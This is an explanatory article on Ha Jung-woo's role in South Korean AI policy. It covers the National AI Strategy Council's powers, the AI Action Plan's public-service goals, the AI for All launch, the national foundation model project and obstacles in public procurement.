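# Ha Jung-woo on AI adoption in government and public services

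## Who is Ha Jung-woo, and what power does he have over the government's use of AI?

Ha Jung-woo is a South Korean computer scientist who has held two of the most senior AI posts in President Lee Jae-myung's government. He led AI research at the internet company Naver and became the country's first senior presidential secretary for AI in June 2025. He left in April 2026 to run for parliament, lost, and returned to government on 31 August 2026 as standing vice chair of the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy. The Council, which Lee chairs, coordinates AI policy across ministries. Ha argues that the state should use AI early and widely to improve public services and give Korean AI firms a first large customer. He has not had charge of a ministry in either post, so he influences how government offices use AI through other people's plans, budgets and performance reviews.

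### From Naver to the presidential office

Ha was born in Busan in 1977 and took his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in computer science at Seoul National University. He spent nine years as a research leader in Naver's AI division, where he led the development and commercial launch of the company's Korean large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT (The Korea Times, 2025). The current version is HyperCLOVA X. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Twin Engines" Ha Jungwoo and Bae Kyunghoon*, he also headed a team on large-scale AI for the public sector at the Digital Platform Government Committee, a presidential advisory body. He therefore already knew the state's use of AI as both a supplier and an adviser.

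The idea most closely tied to Ha is "sovereign AI", a country's ability to build and run its own AI models without depending on foreign suppliers. The case for it is partly cultural, since foreign models have labelled the East Sea the Sea of Japan and given bizarre explanations of Korean artworks (BizHankook, *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary*). The rest of the case concerns access to foreign models. In August 2026, Ha pointed to June's US export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model and warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha developed the argument for sovereign AI at his former employer, which was selling Korean-language AI at home and pursuing deals in Saudi Arabia and the Philippines. The argument suited the company's commercial interests, though that does not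 make it wrong.

Lee appointed Ha to the new post of senior secretary on 15 June 2025. The senior secretary reports to the presidential chief of staff for policy and handles national investment and policy on AI infrastructure. Early doubts were about whether Ha and the incoming science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon from LG's AI institute, could lead large organisations, and whether a fixation on sovereign AI would crowd out other work.

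### The speech of 25 June 2025

Ten days into the job, Ha spoke about public AX at the interior ministry's Electronic Government Day ceremony. His remarks are the clearest early statement of what he wants from the public sector. "AX" is Korean shorthand for AI transformation. Moon Myeongjae, co-chair of the Public Data Strategy Committee, also spoke that day and described public AX as a full redesign of administrative processes and public services around AI. By that definition, adding a chatbot to an unchanged application form does not count as public AX.

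Ha made an economic claim and an administrative one. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo AI Chief* (2025), the economic claim was that public AX would play a "priming role" for AI adoption across the country. He said that the United States, the United Kingdom and China were already driving the growth of their AI industries in this way. That causal claim is contestable, since the American and Chinese industries also have enormous private markets.

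Ha urged ministries to change completely how officials work and to offer people personalised services before they ask, whereas government usually waits for an application. He wanted each ministry's chief AI officer (CAIO) to lead the change. At the exhibition beside the ceremony, Naver Cloud, where Ha had worked until that month, showed how the Bank of Korea used HyperCLOVA X.

### What a presidential secretary can do

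Ha wrote *AI War 2.0* with the consultant Han Sang-gi while still at Naver, and it came out just after his appointment as a presidential secretary. In the book, he wrote that presidential secretaries "are only assistants", so some other body has to take responsibility and carry policy out. Korea Economic Daily's *AI Chief Secretary Ha Jung-woo stresses in his book* quotes him as wanting a separate ministry for AI and digital innovation with its own planning and budget powers. He thought that merely raising the science minister to deputy prime minister would mean nothing without real authority. The government did raise the minister's rank, but it did not create the ministry Ha had asked for.

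As senior secretary for AI, Ha had access to the president and chaired the CAIO council, which brings together the chief AI officers (CAIOs) of each ministry, all of vice-minister rank. The AI Action Plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), assigns the chair to the senior secretary. The chair can put a question to every ministry at once and press for an answer from people senior enough to give one, but can only convene and persuade them, since vice ministers still answer to their ministers.

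### How far is the AI Action Plan his?

The CAIO council's most important business in Ha's time was the AI Action Plan, which is also the government's statutory-style "basic plan" for AI from 2026 to 2028. The Council began work on the plan at its launch on 8 September 2025. Its sub-committees and task forces held about 100 meetings over the next three months, followed by an overnight debate and discussion in the CAIO council, and a draft was ready in November. In December the Council presented the draft to 330 institutions and took public comments. It published the final version with the science ministry in February 2026.

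The result is 99 tasks in 12 areas, one of which is public AX, and 326 recommendations. Although they are called recommendations, the Council says the ministries must carry them out, and each one names a responsible ministry and a deadline, usually a quarter of a particular year. For example, one requires the interior ministry to set stricter quality standards for public data by March 2026, so that developers can use the data to train AI. The science ministry is responsible for far more of the work than any other ministry.

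| Who must act | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Science ministry | 121 |
| Education ministry | 32 |
| Industry ministry | 31 |
| Interior ministry | 25 |
| Defence ministry | 23 |
| The Council itself | 9 |
| All other bodies | 85 |

The Council set 81 of the deadlines for the first quarter of 2026, 185 for the rest of that year, and only 60 for 2027 and after.

Ha influenced this plan, but its contents shouldn't be treated as his opinions. He was secretary throughout the drafting and chaired one of the bodies that discussed it. 최 and 안 (2026) write in *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져⋯정책 설계 넘어 성과 내야* that he also led both the Council's launch and its early policy design. Some of the plan matches his book. He had called for a national superintelligence institute where top researchers would work only on human-level general AI, and under the plan the science ministry is to found one by the end of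 2026. He also wanted services to reach people without their having to ask, and the plan aims for a welfare system that no longer depends on people applying.

Other parts of the plan differ from the book. The book proposed securing 500,000 advanced AI chips by 2030 through a partnership with private companies, while the plan commits the science ministry to at least 50,000 by the end of 2028, a figure from an earlier pledge by Lee's government. Ha was also not running the Council at the time; Im Moon-young was its standing vice chair. Dozens of outside experts worked in the sub-committees, and the plan's cover carries the names of the Council and the science ministry. The record shows little more than that Ha was one of the people who coordinated the plan.

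### The gap of 2026

Two months after publication, both of the government's leading AI officials left to run for parliament. Lee accepted Ha's resignation on 28 April 2026, and the next day the ruling Democratic Party presented him as its candidate for a by-election in Busan's Buk-gu Gap district. Im left in May to run in Gwangju. Im won a seat on 3 June, but Ha lost.

People in the industry were unhappy. One cloud company official told Digital Today that it was "an extremely bewildering decision" when the national AI model project and the state computing centre were both unfinished. Others suggested, more charitably, that Ha had seen the limits of what an aide can do and wanted to push AI laws through the National Assembly. This is plausible, given what he had written about presidential secretaries.

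Bae, by now science minister and deputy prime minister, also took over as the Council's vice chair. At his first meeting, on 14 May, the Council reviewed the plan's opening quarter and found that 288 of the 326 recommendations were proceeding as planned and 38 needed more work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026), whose translation garbles Bae's name. Ministries assessed themselves before the Council's experts reviewed the results, and 245 of the recommendations were not yet due, so for most of them "as planned" meant only that they were not yet behind schedule.

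Still, the work continued without Ha, who has credited Bae with keeping it going. But some tasks needed the Council's own attention. It had given itself until the end of June 2026 to design new rules for how an AI-based government should buy, build and run its systems, and it had no full-time vice chair when that deadline arrived. By 6 August, the secretary's post had been empty for 100 days, according to 박 (2026) in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*, and people in industry and universities were openly worried about a loss of direction.

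### What the vice chair can do

President Lee filled both posts on 30 August. He made Lee Hae-min, a former Google employee and sitting member of the National Assembly, senior secretary, and gave Ha the Council job, which is equal in rank to a minister's. The next day, Ha told reporters that the Council had spent its first year on strategy and would now concentrate on results that people can feel. *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차* (박, 2026) reported that a week later he named the handling of civil petitions and national taxes as areas where people should feel those results.

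Ha's new powers are more formal than his old ones. Starting in 2026, the Council's evaluation of each ministry's AI policy counts towards that ministry's performance review. As ministries draw up their budgets, the Council also examines whether AI programmes are important and necessary. Between these yearly reviews, Ha plans to work through the CAIO council, where he said most sharp disagreements already get settled. Financial News' *AI policy shifts from strategy to execution* (2026) quotes him calling the evaluation and budget role "a major mechanism to lead policy coordination". In remarks carried by Money Today's *Ha Jeong-woo* (2026), he said the Digital Platform Government Committee, where he chaired a sub-committee, had no such systems.

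How much these powers influence ministries is less certain. A bad mark matters to a ministry only if it counts for enough of the overall score, and in May 2026 the Council's members were still discussing how to apply the new AI indicators. The power to review a budget is also much weaker than control over it. In his book, Ha wrote that any AI authority must have both the power to coordinate and the power to plan budgets. On paper, the Council can coordinate, but it has only a say in budgets, and the ministries keep the money.

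Ministries also run the programmes. If the Council wants an AI service that handles citizens' complaints, it can write a recommendation with a deadline, bring the vice ministers together when they disagree, lend them experts, question the budget line and mark down a ministry that stalls. But it cannot build the service. The science ministry supplies models and computing power, and the interior ministry and other agencies have to change the administrative service itself. This is consistent with the Council's own summary of its first year, in Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026), in which its public AX sub-committee "supported" the early introduction of an integrated complaints platform.

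The division of work between the Council and the presidential office is less clear, because the people involved describe it differently. The day before Ha took office, *李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* (장, 2026) described a three-way split in which the presidential office coordinates ministries, the Council works out medium- and long-term strategy with companies and universities, and the science ministry executes. According to *Korea’s AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push* (Jie, 2026), Ha instead assigned long-term planning and policy monitoring to the presidential office and claimed coordination for the Council. Both offices therefore have some claim to settling disputes between ministries. If the arrangement in the Action Plan still holds, Lee Hae-min now chairs the CAIO council on which Ha says he will rely. 장 reports concern in the industry that several bodies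 will review the same project and add steps to each decision. The rivalry may ease because the senior secretary also has to cover science, population and climate policy, which leaves less time for AI.

### The "revolving door" criticism

The opposition People Power Party objected to Ha's return before it happened. On 20 June 2026, less than three weeks after his election defeat, it responded to reports that he was the favourite for the Council post by demanding that the president withdraw a "revolving door" appointment that it said treated the public with contempt, as Edaily's *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 검토에…국힘 "국민 우습게 아는 회전문 인사* (2026) reported. In Korean politics the phrase usually refers to giving the same insiders one government job after another, more than to people moving between companies and the state. The party was complaining that Ha had quit a senior AI post to run for a seat, lost, and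 was about to get another post.

Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, defended the choice by saying that Ha was a recognised expert who had helped to launch the Council and knew its work. On his first day, Ha said that people may call it a revolving door, but "it will not be a problem if we deliver results". Results are a fair standard for judging an official, but they do not answer a complaint about how he got the job. The Council also monitors the Action Plan and grades the ministries that carry it out, so if it reported good results, Ha's own organisation would be judging work that he helped to set.

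## What would change for citizens and officials?

On 8 September 2026, Ha promised that people would feel results in two areas, petitions and national tax, which cover much of the contact people have with the state. In Korea, a petition (*minwon*) is any request a person files with a public office, from an application for a certificate to a complaint. Ha conceded at the same event that citizens might not yet have seen such results. According to Money Today, he stressed the gain in computing power, which had helped developers who previously could not get AI chips.

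### The plan's service principles

In the AI Action Plan's chapter on public AX, the Council (국가인공지능전략위원회) lists twelve principles for government services. Citizens should be able to use one ID for every service, and agencies must offer several ways to prove identity, including one for people without a smartphone. No office should ask for a paper document that the government already holds. Citizens would instead give permission to view the record, and banks, telecoms companies and other private services would adopt the same arrangement in stages.

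Everyone who qualifies for welfare should receive it without having to ask. A single window, run with AI, should receive and process every petition. Private companies should also be able to build government services into their own apps through open interfaces. The Council names two kinds. Open API gives one program a standard way to request data or actions from another, and OpenMCP does the same for AI assistants.

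Some less prominent rules could matter just as much. The most senior person responsible for a service must help test it with members of the public, and may approve its release only after using it. Each service must publish its average loading speed and how often and for how long it breaks down. The Council also wants ministries to carry out the sound parts of the digital plans left by the Digital Platform Government Committee, so parts of this agenda predate the present government.

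### One benefit, before and after

The child allowance, a monthly payment for children below a set age, is a simple case because it does not depend on the parents' income. Parents have to apply for it, and the Council lists the Child Allowance Act among the laws to amend so that welfare no longer depends on applications. The Council does not set out the new procedure step by step, so the third column below shows what its principles imply.

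| Step | Today | Under the plan | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | Parents register the child | Parents register the child, and this starts the check for the allowance | Birth record, child's registration number |
| Claim | A parent applies at a community centre or online | The state contacts the parent | Family relationship, contact details |
| Identity | The parent shows an ID card or logs in | The parent confirms with the single government ID | Parent's identity |
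| Eligibility | An official checks the application against state records | Software checks the same records | Child's age, nationality and residence |
| Payment | The local government pays into the account named on the form | The local government pays into an account already on file, or asks for one | Bank account and its holder |

The state already holds nearly all the data needed for this benefit, and bank account details are the most likely to be missing. An income-tested benefit is much harder because the software would also need to know who lives in the household and what they earn, own and owe. Tax offices, banks and other bodies hold that information separately, and some of it will be out of date for a person who lost a job last month. Combining these records also creates a privacy risk.

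Two of the principles conflict here. If an office needs parents' permission to view their records, a parent who has never heard of the allowance will not have given that permission. The government would need either standing permission granted in advance or a law that allows the check without permission. The Council seems aware of the problem, since it asks for a list of the data, common standards and legal changes that automatic welfare would require. Five named laws are up for amendment, including the Framework Act on Social Security. These amendments probably matter more to the parent in the example than any improvement in the AI.

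Automatic welfare is still a goal. In a speech on 25 November, reported in ZDNet Korea's *윤호중 행안부 장관 "AI 활용해 정부 일하는 방식 혁신하겠다"* (2026), Interior Minister Yun Ho-jung promised that the government would use AI to offer people the services they need before they ask.

### New tools and rewards for officials

Ministries keep their documents, minutes and petitions in separate systems. The Council says that officials therefore write the same reports twice, review the same questions again and wait for other ministries to reply. It proposes a shared work-management system in which AI gathers the history of a policy, the evidence behind it and earlier exchanges between ministries, and picks out the main issues. The AI models would come from the AI platform that all ministries share.

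These changes depend on software being able to read government files. Many official documents are in HWP, the format of a Korean word processor. The Council's data sub-committee has drawn up guidelines that include converting HWP files into a format AI can use. The Action Plan calls for a legal duty to make public data machine-readable. Data would also have to meet the "FAIR" standard, meaning that people and programs can find it, access it, combine it with other data and reuse it.

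Officials would get training suited to their jobs, with certificates. Some would become "AI Champions", in-house specialists who use AI to solve administrative problems. The target is 20,000 by 2030, about 2% of the staff of administrative bodies and public institutions. On the day of Ha's statement, the interior ministry told the cabinet how it would encourage them. *Korea offers incentives to expand AI across government* (Yoon, 2026) reports that officials who use AI will earn cash and points towards promotion.

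The ministry also promised better equipment for the AI Government Lab, a platform it opened in July 2026 where officials build prototypes, partly by describing what they want to an AI coding tool in ordinary language. In a ministry survey, 68% of respondents named poor development infrastructure and a lack of subscriptions to AI coding tools as major obstacles. Keen officials had been relying on their own skill and initiative. The tools may matter more to them than the bonus, since a promotion point does little to help someone whose office lacks the software to build anything.

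The rewards are meant to address a different problem, which the Council calls a culture of avoiding risk. Officials who try something new may have to justify it to auditors, and the existing awards do little to offset that. The Council pairs the rewards with audit immunity for this reason. Much depends on what earns points. If the ministry counts the tools officials build, they will build many, and some will be useless.

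AI is also changing whom the state wants to hire. The personnel minister, Tschoe Dong-seok, expects it to take over simple and repetitive tasks, leaving officials to make policy judgments, handle complex problems and deal with the public. Recruitment currently relies heavily on exams that test knowledge. Lee (2026), in *AI will put premium on human judgment in Korea's civil service*, reports that by 2029 the ministry will extend an aptitude test in reasoning and data analysis to Grade 9 recruits.

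### The service due on 15 December

AI for All is the government's programme to give everyone in Korea access to AI services. A public service of the same name is due to launch on 15 December 2026. On 2 December, the science ministry said the companies were putting their services through a final review, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

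It is really three services under one brand. The ministry chose teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao from six bidders in August, as 안 and 정 (2026) report in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수*. All three use Korean models:

- SK Telecom builds on its own A.X K2, along with other Korean models. People will be able to reach the service by phone call and text message as well as through an app, which should help older people. The company plans to issue 83 kinds of certificate through Government24, the state's online portal, and PASS, an identity app.
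- KT combines its own models with those of Upstage and Motif Technologies. Besides offering a separate app, it is adding the assistant to the search portal Daum, to property and shopping sites, and to its television service.
- Kakao uses its Kanana models and LG's EXAONE inside KakaoTalk, a messaging app with about 48 million users. It wants the assistant to complete administrative tasks, bookings and payments.

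*SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색* (서, 2026) describes an SK Telecom idea for the AI to telephone restaurants and offices that have no online interface and do the user's business by voice. It is unclear how much of this will be ready on the first day. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet on 1 December that the service would include a chatbot to help with government services such as tax and certificates, and would use people's location to suggest relevant ones. The service is also meant to connect to government systems and have "agentic" functions, which means it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

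AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) reports that Bae put the technology at almost 90% of the quality of some foreign companies' paid services. A day later he said its quality matched that of global companies' services. Neither report names a test behind these comparisons, so they are best read as promotion by a minister. The comparison still matters because Koreans can already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and Segye Ilbo's *전화·카톡·검색으로 쓰는 국산 AI…* (2026) predicts that the project's success will depend on how well it stands out from them. A link to government systems could give people a better reason to switch than general quality.

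The service will be free to users at launch. For 2026 the state is lending the teams 512 Nvidia B200 chips, 256 for the top-ranked team and 128 for each of the others. (서 gives 512 for each team, but the breakdown by 안 and 정 supports 512 in total.) That is about one chip for every 100,000 residents, so the companies will probably need their own capacity if the service becomes popular. The government plans to help pay for serving the whole population from 2027.

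Who pays after that is unsettled. Ha said in September that the state should start with vouchers and that people could later pay small fees, such as 1,000 or 2,000 won (roughly $0.75 to $1.50), once they found the services useful. At the December cabinet meeting, President Lee suggested nearly the opposite, that users might receive a "data dividend" in return for sharing records of how they use AI.

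AI for All comes closest to meeting the Action Plan's principle that private apps should be able to offer public services. It does less to meet the principle that people should not have to submit papers. An assistant that fetches a certificate in seconds is convenient, but many people would not need the certificate if one office could view another's records with permission.

### Delivery against the 2026 deadlines

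Many of the chapter's 2026 deadlines are for plans and draft laws, so a ministry can meet them before citizens notice any difference. The petition window is the clearest example. The interior ministry had until the end of September 2026 to produce a plan for building it, including prototype work, but the chapter gives no date for opening it.

| Task | Deadline | Published position |
|---|---|---|
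| Common AI platform | End of 2026 | Built by August 2026 |
| Plan for the AI petition window | End of September 2026 | The Council said in September that it had supported "early implementation" |
| Draft amendments on machine-readable data | End of June 2026 | The Council reported guidelines in September |
| Targets and training plan for AI Champions | End of March 2026 | Target of 20,000 by 2030; further support announced in September |
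| All official documents in cloud storage that AI can use | End of 2026 | Deadline still to come |
| Welfare without application | None in this chapter | Still a goal on 25 November |

The common platform already supports a service for the public. *공공 AX 기반 행정 혁신 전략* (신, 2026), a brief for Gwacheon Urban Corporation, a city-owned company near Seoul, describes Government24 AI, which lets people ask about benefits and procedures in everyday language. It draws on 22,166 entries, including 14,413 on benefits and other public services and 6,074 on types of petition set by law, and replies with an answer and a link. This should help a parent who does not know that the child allowance exists. But the parent still has to apply, so the service falls short of the redesign that Moon Myeongjae described as public AX in 2025.

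Figures on officials' use of AI mostly measure activity. By 3 September, 2,073 public employees had registered as developers through the government's development repository. That is about 0.2% of the workforce, assuming 20,000 employees make up 2%. They had registered 770 projects and shared 376 of them with other agencies. This is quick growth for a platform that opened in July, but the figures don't show how many agencies have adopted a tool built by another agency's staff.

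The reported time savings are large. 신 reports that the National Information Society Agency cut the review time for each of 94 internal regulations by 67% by using AI to look for typing errors and wrong citations. Its AI check for overlapping funding proposals cut review time by 91.3%. The brief doesn't give the hours before and after, or the time staff spent checking the AI's work, which may offset part of the savings. 신 seems aware of this problem and advises agencies to stop projects that need too much human involvement for the work they save. Both examples are narrow checking tasks in one specialist agency, so they are weak evidence about petitions or tax.

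Smaller bodies have further to go. 신 cites a survey by the Software Policy & Research Institute in which 82.4% of provincial and metropolitan governments had adopted AI, against 50.7% of public institutions, a group that includes local public companies. The obstacles at the local companies are mundane:

- Budgets cover one year and a single act of building, while an AI system needs money every year for computing and fresh data.
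- Records sit in PDF and HWP files on individual employees' computers, and cleaning them up takes a great deal of time and money.
- Limits on staff numbers make it hard to hire AI specialists, and there is too little retraining for existing staff.
- Privacy law and security rules mean strict reviews before an office can use generative AI.

신 recommends that local companies use the common platform and subscribe to approved commercial services instead of building their own. This would ease the shortage of money and specialists, but someone would still have to sort the files.

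Korea does better in international rankings. In the OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation*, a review based on data from before the Action Plan, Korea ranks first of 33 countries for AI maturity in government, scoring 0.89 out of 1 against an average of 0.53. The score comes from a 2023 index that covers strategies, oversight bodies and transparency rules as well as how far governments use AI. A country can therefore score very well while its citizens notice little difference, which fits Ha's own admission.

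The OECD's survey of 13 Korean public institutions had more mixed results. Eight used AI in their internal work and eight used it for services and policymaking, but none used it for financial management, procurement or fraud prevention. The OECD did find a procurement tool elsewhere in the public sector that had cut document preparation time by 70%. Institutions also told the OECD they struggle to compete with private employers for people with AI skills.

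The OECD also found that Korea, unlike the United States, keeps no complete and current public list of its government AI projects. Agencies do not have to publish their systems, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what ministries have delivered. Under the Action Plan, the Council is to publish a white paper on each ministry's AI results every year from 2027.

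## Can government buying build a Korean AI industry?

The government also wants its AI services to give Korean AI firms a market. The Council (국가인공지능전략위원회) makes Ha's 2025 "priming role" argument more fully in the AI Action Plan. It calls the state Korea's largest single economic actor and wants the state to become the AI industry's first customer.

### The argument, step by step

The Council sets out its reasoning partly in the chapter on public AX and partly in a passage on vouchers. Put together, it runs like this:

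1. Young AI firms have too few early buyers, because private companies can spend little on language models and AI agents until a market for them exists.
2. The state fills the gap by buying AI for its own offices and by helping companies to buy it.
3. These sales bring the firms revenue, and use in public offices gives them a test record.
4. Revenue and a record attract outside investors, whose money pays for better products.
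5. The firms export those products.

The government can start by placing an order with a Korean AI firm, but investors decide whether to fund the firm and foreign buyers decide whether to buy from it. In these passages, the Council names no Korean AI firm that has gone from a government order to private investment and sales abroad.

이's *민간투자(PPP) 기반 공공 SW 사업 혁신* describes an older example from Singapore: TradeNet, a system for customs and trade paperwork that opened in 1989. The government set up a special company, now called CrimsonLogic, to build and run it. The company is funded by user fees, and other countries have used TradeNet as a model. So a state order can create a lasting business, but Korean AI companies can't count on the same demand, because traders have to file customs papers and nobody has to use a Korean AI model.

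The Council's export plans are at an early stage. It wants Korean firms to sell abroad in groups that offer everything from power and cooling to models and security, starting with emerging markets such as the Middle East. It also wants to export Korea's way of running a government with AI. The timetable for this is odd because the interior ministry had to sign up partners by June 2026 but had until September to work out what they would export. Letters of intent from buyers are due in the third quarter of 2027.

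### Ha's plan for the state to withdraw

On 8 September 2026, someone asked Ha whether an industry that grows on government support could ever compete without it. He replied that no country except the United States and China can leave AI competition to private companies alone (안, 2026, *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요*). He said the government should supply laws, institutions and money, while companies do the work and invest in research.

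Ha still wants the support to end, and called AI for All, the public service due this month, the starting point. Companies train their models on the data people generate when they use an AI assistant, and the better service attracts more users. Once enough people are willing to pay for it, the state can "fade out". Ha wants the same cycle to work abroad, so that Korea exports intelligence instead of just renting out data centres.

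This differs from the case Ha made in 2025, when the state was a customer buying AI for its own work, because here the state pays for a consumer service until the public starts paying for it. The cycle is plausible, but foreign companies run it too, and the popular ones have more users. Korean companies would also need people's consent, or another legal basis, to reuse their conversations.

### Which models would officials use?

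The common AI platform is the state's main route to AI models. Every ministry connects to one gateway, which passes an official's request to a model and returns the answer. The Council argues that if each ministry built its own system, technical standards and data formats would diverge and ministries would struggle to exchange documents. Ministries still build their own services on top of the gateway. Because those services connect to the gateway rather than to a particular model, the government can change the model without rebuilding them.

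The Council firmly opposes depending on any one model and wants to be free to switch whenever a better one appears. It also promises officials the best-performing AI for their work.

But in the same plan, the Council also wants the state's AI projects to use models from the national foundation model project as their basic model. The science ministry is to secure these models in stages by the end of 2027. These aims conflict whenever the best model is foreign. The gateway is supposed to connect "private and Korean" models, which leaves room for foreign ones but does not settle which should have priority.

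If the government chooses AI models on performance, Korean firms may lose the orders that were supposed to support them. Choosing by nationality would protect those orders, but officials may have to work with weaker tools, and the freedom to switch would be worth much less. The government could compromise by reserving sensitive work for Korean models and choosing on performance everywhere else. Real competition could even help the firms that win, since a foreign buyer learns more from a contract that the supplier could have lost, although an investor would value that contract less for the same reason.

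Switching will also become harder as ministries build on one model. The health ministry is to plan a specialised medical model based on the national one, and the defence ministry is to develop a military model by the end of 2027. A gateway can send a question to a different model immediately, but that model would lack the specialised training.

### The export control on Mythos 5

Ha's main reason for wanting Korean models is the risk of losing access to foreign ones. He expects more export controls like the one the US placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, because such models are so good at hacking. In an interview transcript, iNews24's *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야* (2026), Ha said that people who think the models foreign companies release openly are enough will see no need for Korea to develop "frontier" AI, meaning models at the level of the world's best. But he thinks a gap in access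 to intelligence will become a gap in almost every industry.

Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon shares the worry. In The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, he says that the United States has moved away from open models and that China could eventually do the same. He describes frontier models as "almost like nuclear weapons" when discussing governments' wish to control them.

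The export control is a good reason to have a fallback. It is a weaker reason to buy Korean for every task, since summarising the minutes of a meeting doesn't take a model like Mythos. A fallback must also be close enough to the original to replace it, and Bae's figures show how expensive that would be:

- Korean developers in the national project each receive support worth roughly 500 to 735 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models.
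- A model in the class of Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, or 14 to 20 times as many.
- The hardware alone would cost about 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion), roughly a third of the 10.1 trillion won for AI in the government's 2026 budget proposal.

Fees from AI for All would cover little of this. If ten million people paid 2,000 won a month, the higher of the two amounts Ha has mentioned, the fees would total 240 billion won a year. That is about 7% of the hardware cost, before the companies pay to run the service. Orders for office software are unlikely to cover the rest, so a Korean frontier model would need direct funding.

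### The national foundation model project

The government launched its competition to build Korean models in June 2025. It chose five teams and set a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. After the second evaluation, in August 2026, three teams remained. Motif Technologies, one of KT's partners in AI for All, objected to its elimination.

By then, according to Newsway's *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?* (2026), the science ministry had changed the selection structure and criteria and was reconsidering the contest format itself, because beating other Korean firms does not make a company competitive globally.

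On 31 August, Ha asked whether the project still served its original purpose and could narrow the gap with frontier models. He wanted to judge it on technical excellence and on how well the results spread into industry. A week later he said neither of the first two evaluations had been fully satisfactory. He also asked the science ministry to let the Council take part in the third, according to ZDNet Korea's *국가AI전략위, 독파모 3차 평가 참여하나* (2026).

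The sums involved were growing. 이데일리's *5조 프론티어 AI, 독파모 다음은?* (2026) reported that the state was expected to spend more than 5 trillion won on a frontier programme but had not decided how to run it. Three weeks later, 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 '독파모'…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) described a dispute over rethinking the existing project after the government had put 200 billion won into it.

On 30 September, Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation. Bae insisted that the project would continue and that Korea should pursue frontier AI at the same time. His ministry said it had not decided to end the project or set up a special company for frontier AI.

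The latest news, from 5 October, is that the government will split the project in two, according to ETNews' *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편* (2026). One track will try to build a top-level model that beats the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The other will adapt the teams' existing models for particular industries.

The split is sensible because the project had been trying to serve two quite different buyers. An agency that wants to sort petitions next year needs a cheap, dependable model and doesn't need a promise to catch up with the frontier. But the split also makes the 95% target look doubtful for the models that agencies could buy soon.

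In July, Bae announced a specialised model, meant for the state itself, that would look for weaknesses in computer systems. Developers would further train an existing Korean model on security data and examples of vulnerabilities. Bae promised to begin using it in the public sector before the end of 2026, and to consider private use late this year or early next.

Cybersecurity seems a natural first thing for the government to buy from a Korean supplier, since the state has good reason not to send details of its weaknesses abroad. The Action Plan calls for a Korean cybersecurity model partly for this reason. But Ha considers frontier models most dangerous in hacking. A weaker model may find many ordinary flaws and still miss those that an attacker with a stronger model would find.

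### Three and a half years of planning

Even a ministry that has found the right Korean model may struggle to buy a system built on it. Projects worth 30 billion won (about $20 million) or more must go through an information strategy plan, which sets out the system and its cost, and a preliminary feasibility study, which tests whether the project is worth funding. The Council says these and related steps take at least three and a half years. The headline of 최 (2026), *기획부터 본사업까지 4년…낡은 조달 혁신 없인 '공공 AX' 성공없다*, gives the time from planning to the main project as four years.

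An agency that begins to specify a large AI system today, in December 2026, could not start construction before June 2030. In its defence chapter, the Council puts the development cycle of AI technology at six to twelve months, so three to seven generations of models would appear in the meantime. The specification would also predate the national models, which are not all due until the end of 2027. Ha calls the years to 2030 the "golden time" for AI competition, and nearly all of them would pass before construction began.

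The delay also undermines the argument for the state as first customer. Slow buying favours large IT companies, which need the help least, because a start-up that needs revenue now cannot wait until 2030 for an order.

Shorter planning would not solve every problem. 김 argues in *AI 사업의 본질에 맞는 새로운 사업 관리 패러다임* that the rules treat AI like ordinary software, which does what it is programmed to do. An agency fixes the budget and the list of functions in advance, but nobody knows how accurate an AI system will be until someone has tried it on the agency's data. The price guidelines allow little payment for cleaning data or retraining a model, so developers have little reason to keep improving it. If the system misses its target, the rules do not make clear whether the supplier is to blame.

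김, a visiting professor at the Korean university KAIST, also objects to one-year contracts and to separate contracts for development and operation. A model becomes less accurate as the world changes and its training data goes out of date, a problem known as model drift. Someone has to keep retraining it, and a builder whose contract has ended has no duty to do so. The Council similarly complains about layers of subcontractors and regular changes of operator, which eventually leave nobody who knows why a system was built the way it was.

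### The proposed remedies

The Council gave ministries the following jobs. Most of the deadlines have passed, but they apply to plans and procedures, not to finished reforms.

| Remedy | How it would work | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Public test sites | Agencies try Korean AI products on real work | Budget and operating plan by March 2026 |
| Proposals from firms | A company suggests a project instead of waiting for a tender | Rules for judging proposals and trials by March 2026 |
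| AI vouchers | The state helps companies pay for Korean models and agents | Operating plan by June 2026 |
| Private cloud | Agencies must consider renting commercial computing services | Plan for a gradual move by December 2026 |
| Joined contracts | One arrangement covers both development and operation | New system designed by June 2026 |

Vouchers could work fastest, because the companies that receive them choose the product and no agency has to run a large tender. The Council hopes the vouchers will lead companies to use AI in real work. But a company may buy a product only because the state is paying, and drop it when the voucher runs out.

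Test sites have a different weakness. 이, who works at the National Information Society Agency, writes that public AI pilots quite often end even after showing that the technology works and people want it, because there is no budget for the next stage. The supplier then loses its investment. It still has a test record, but that record is a weak recommendation because the test customer did not go on to buy the product.

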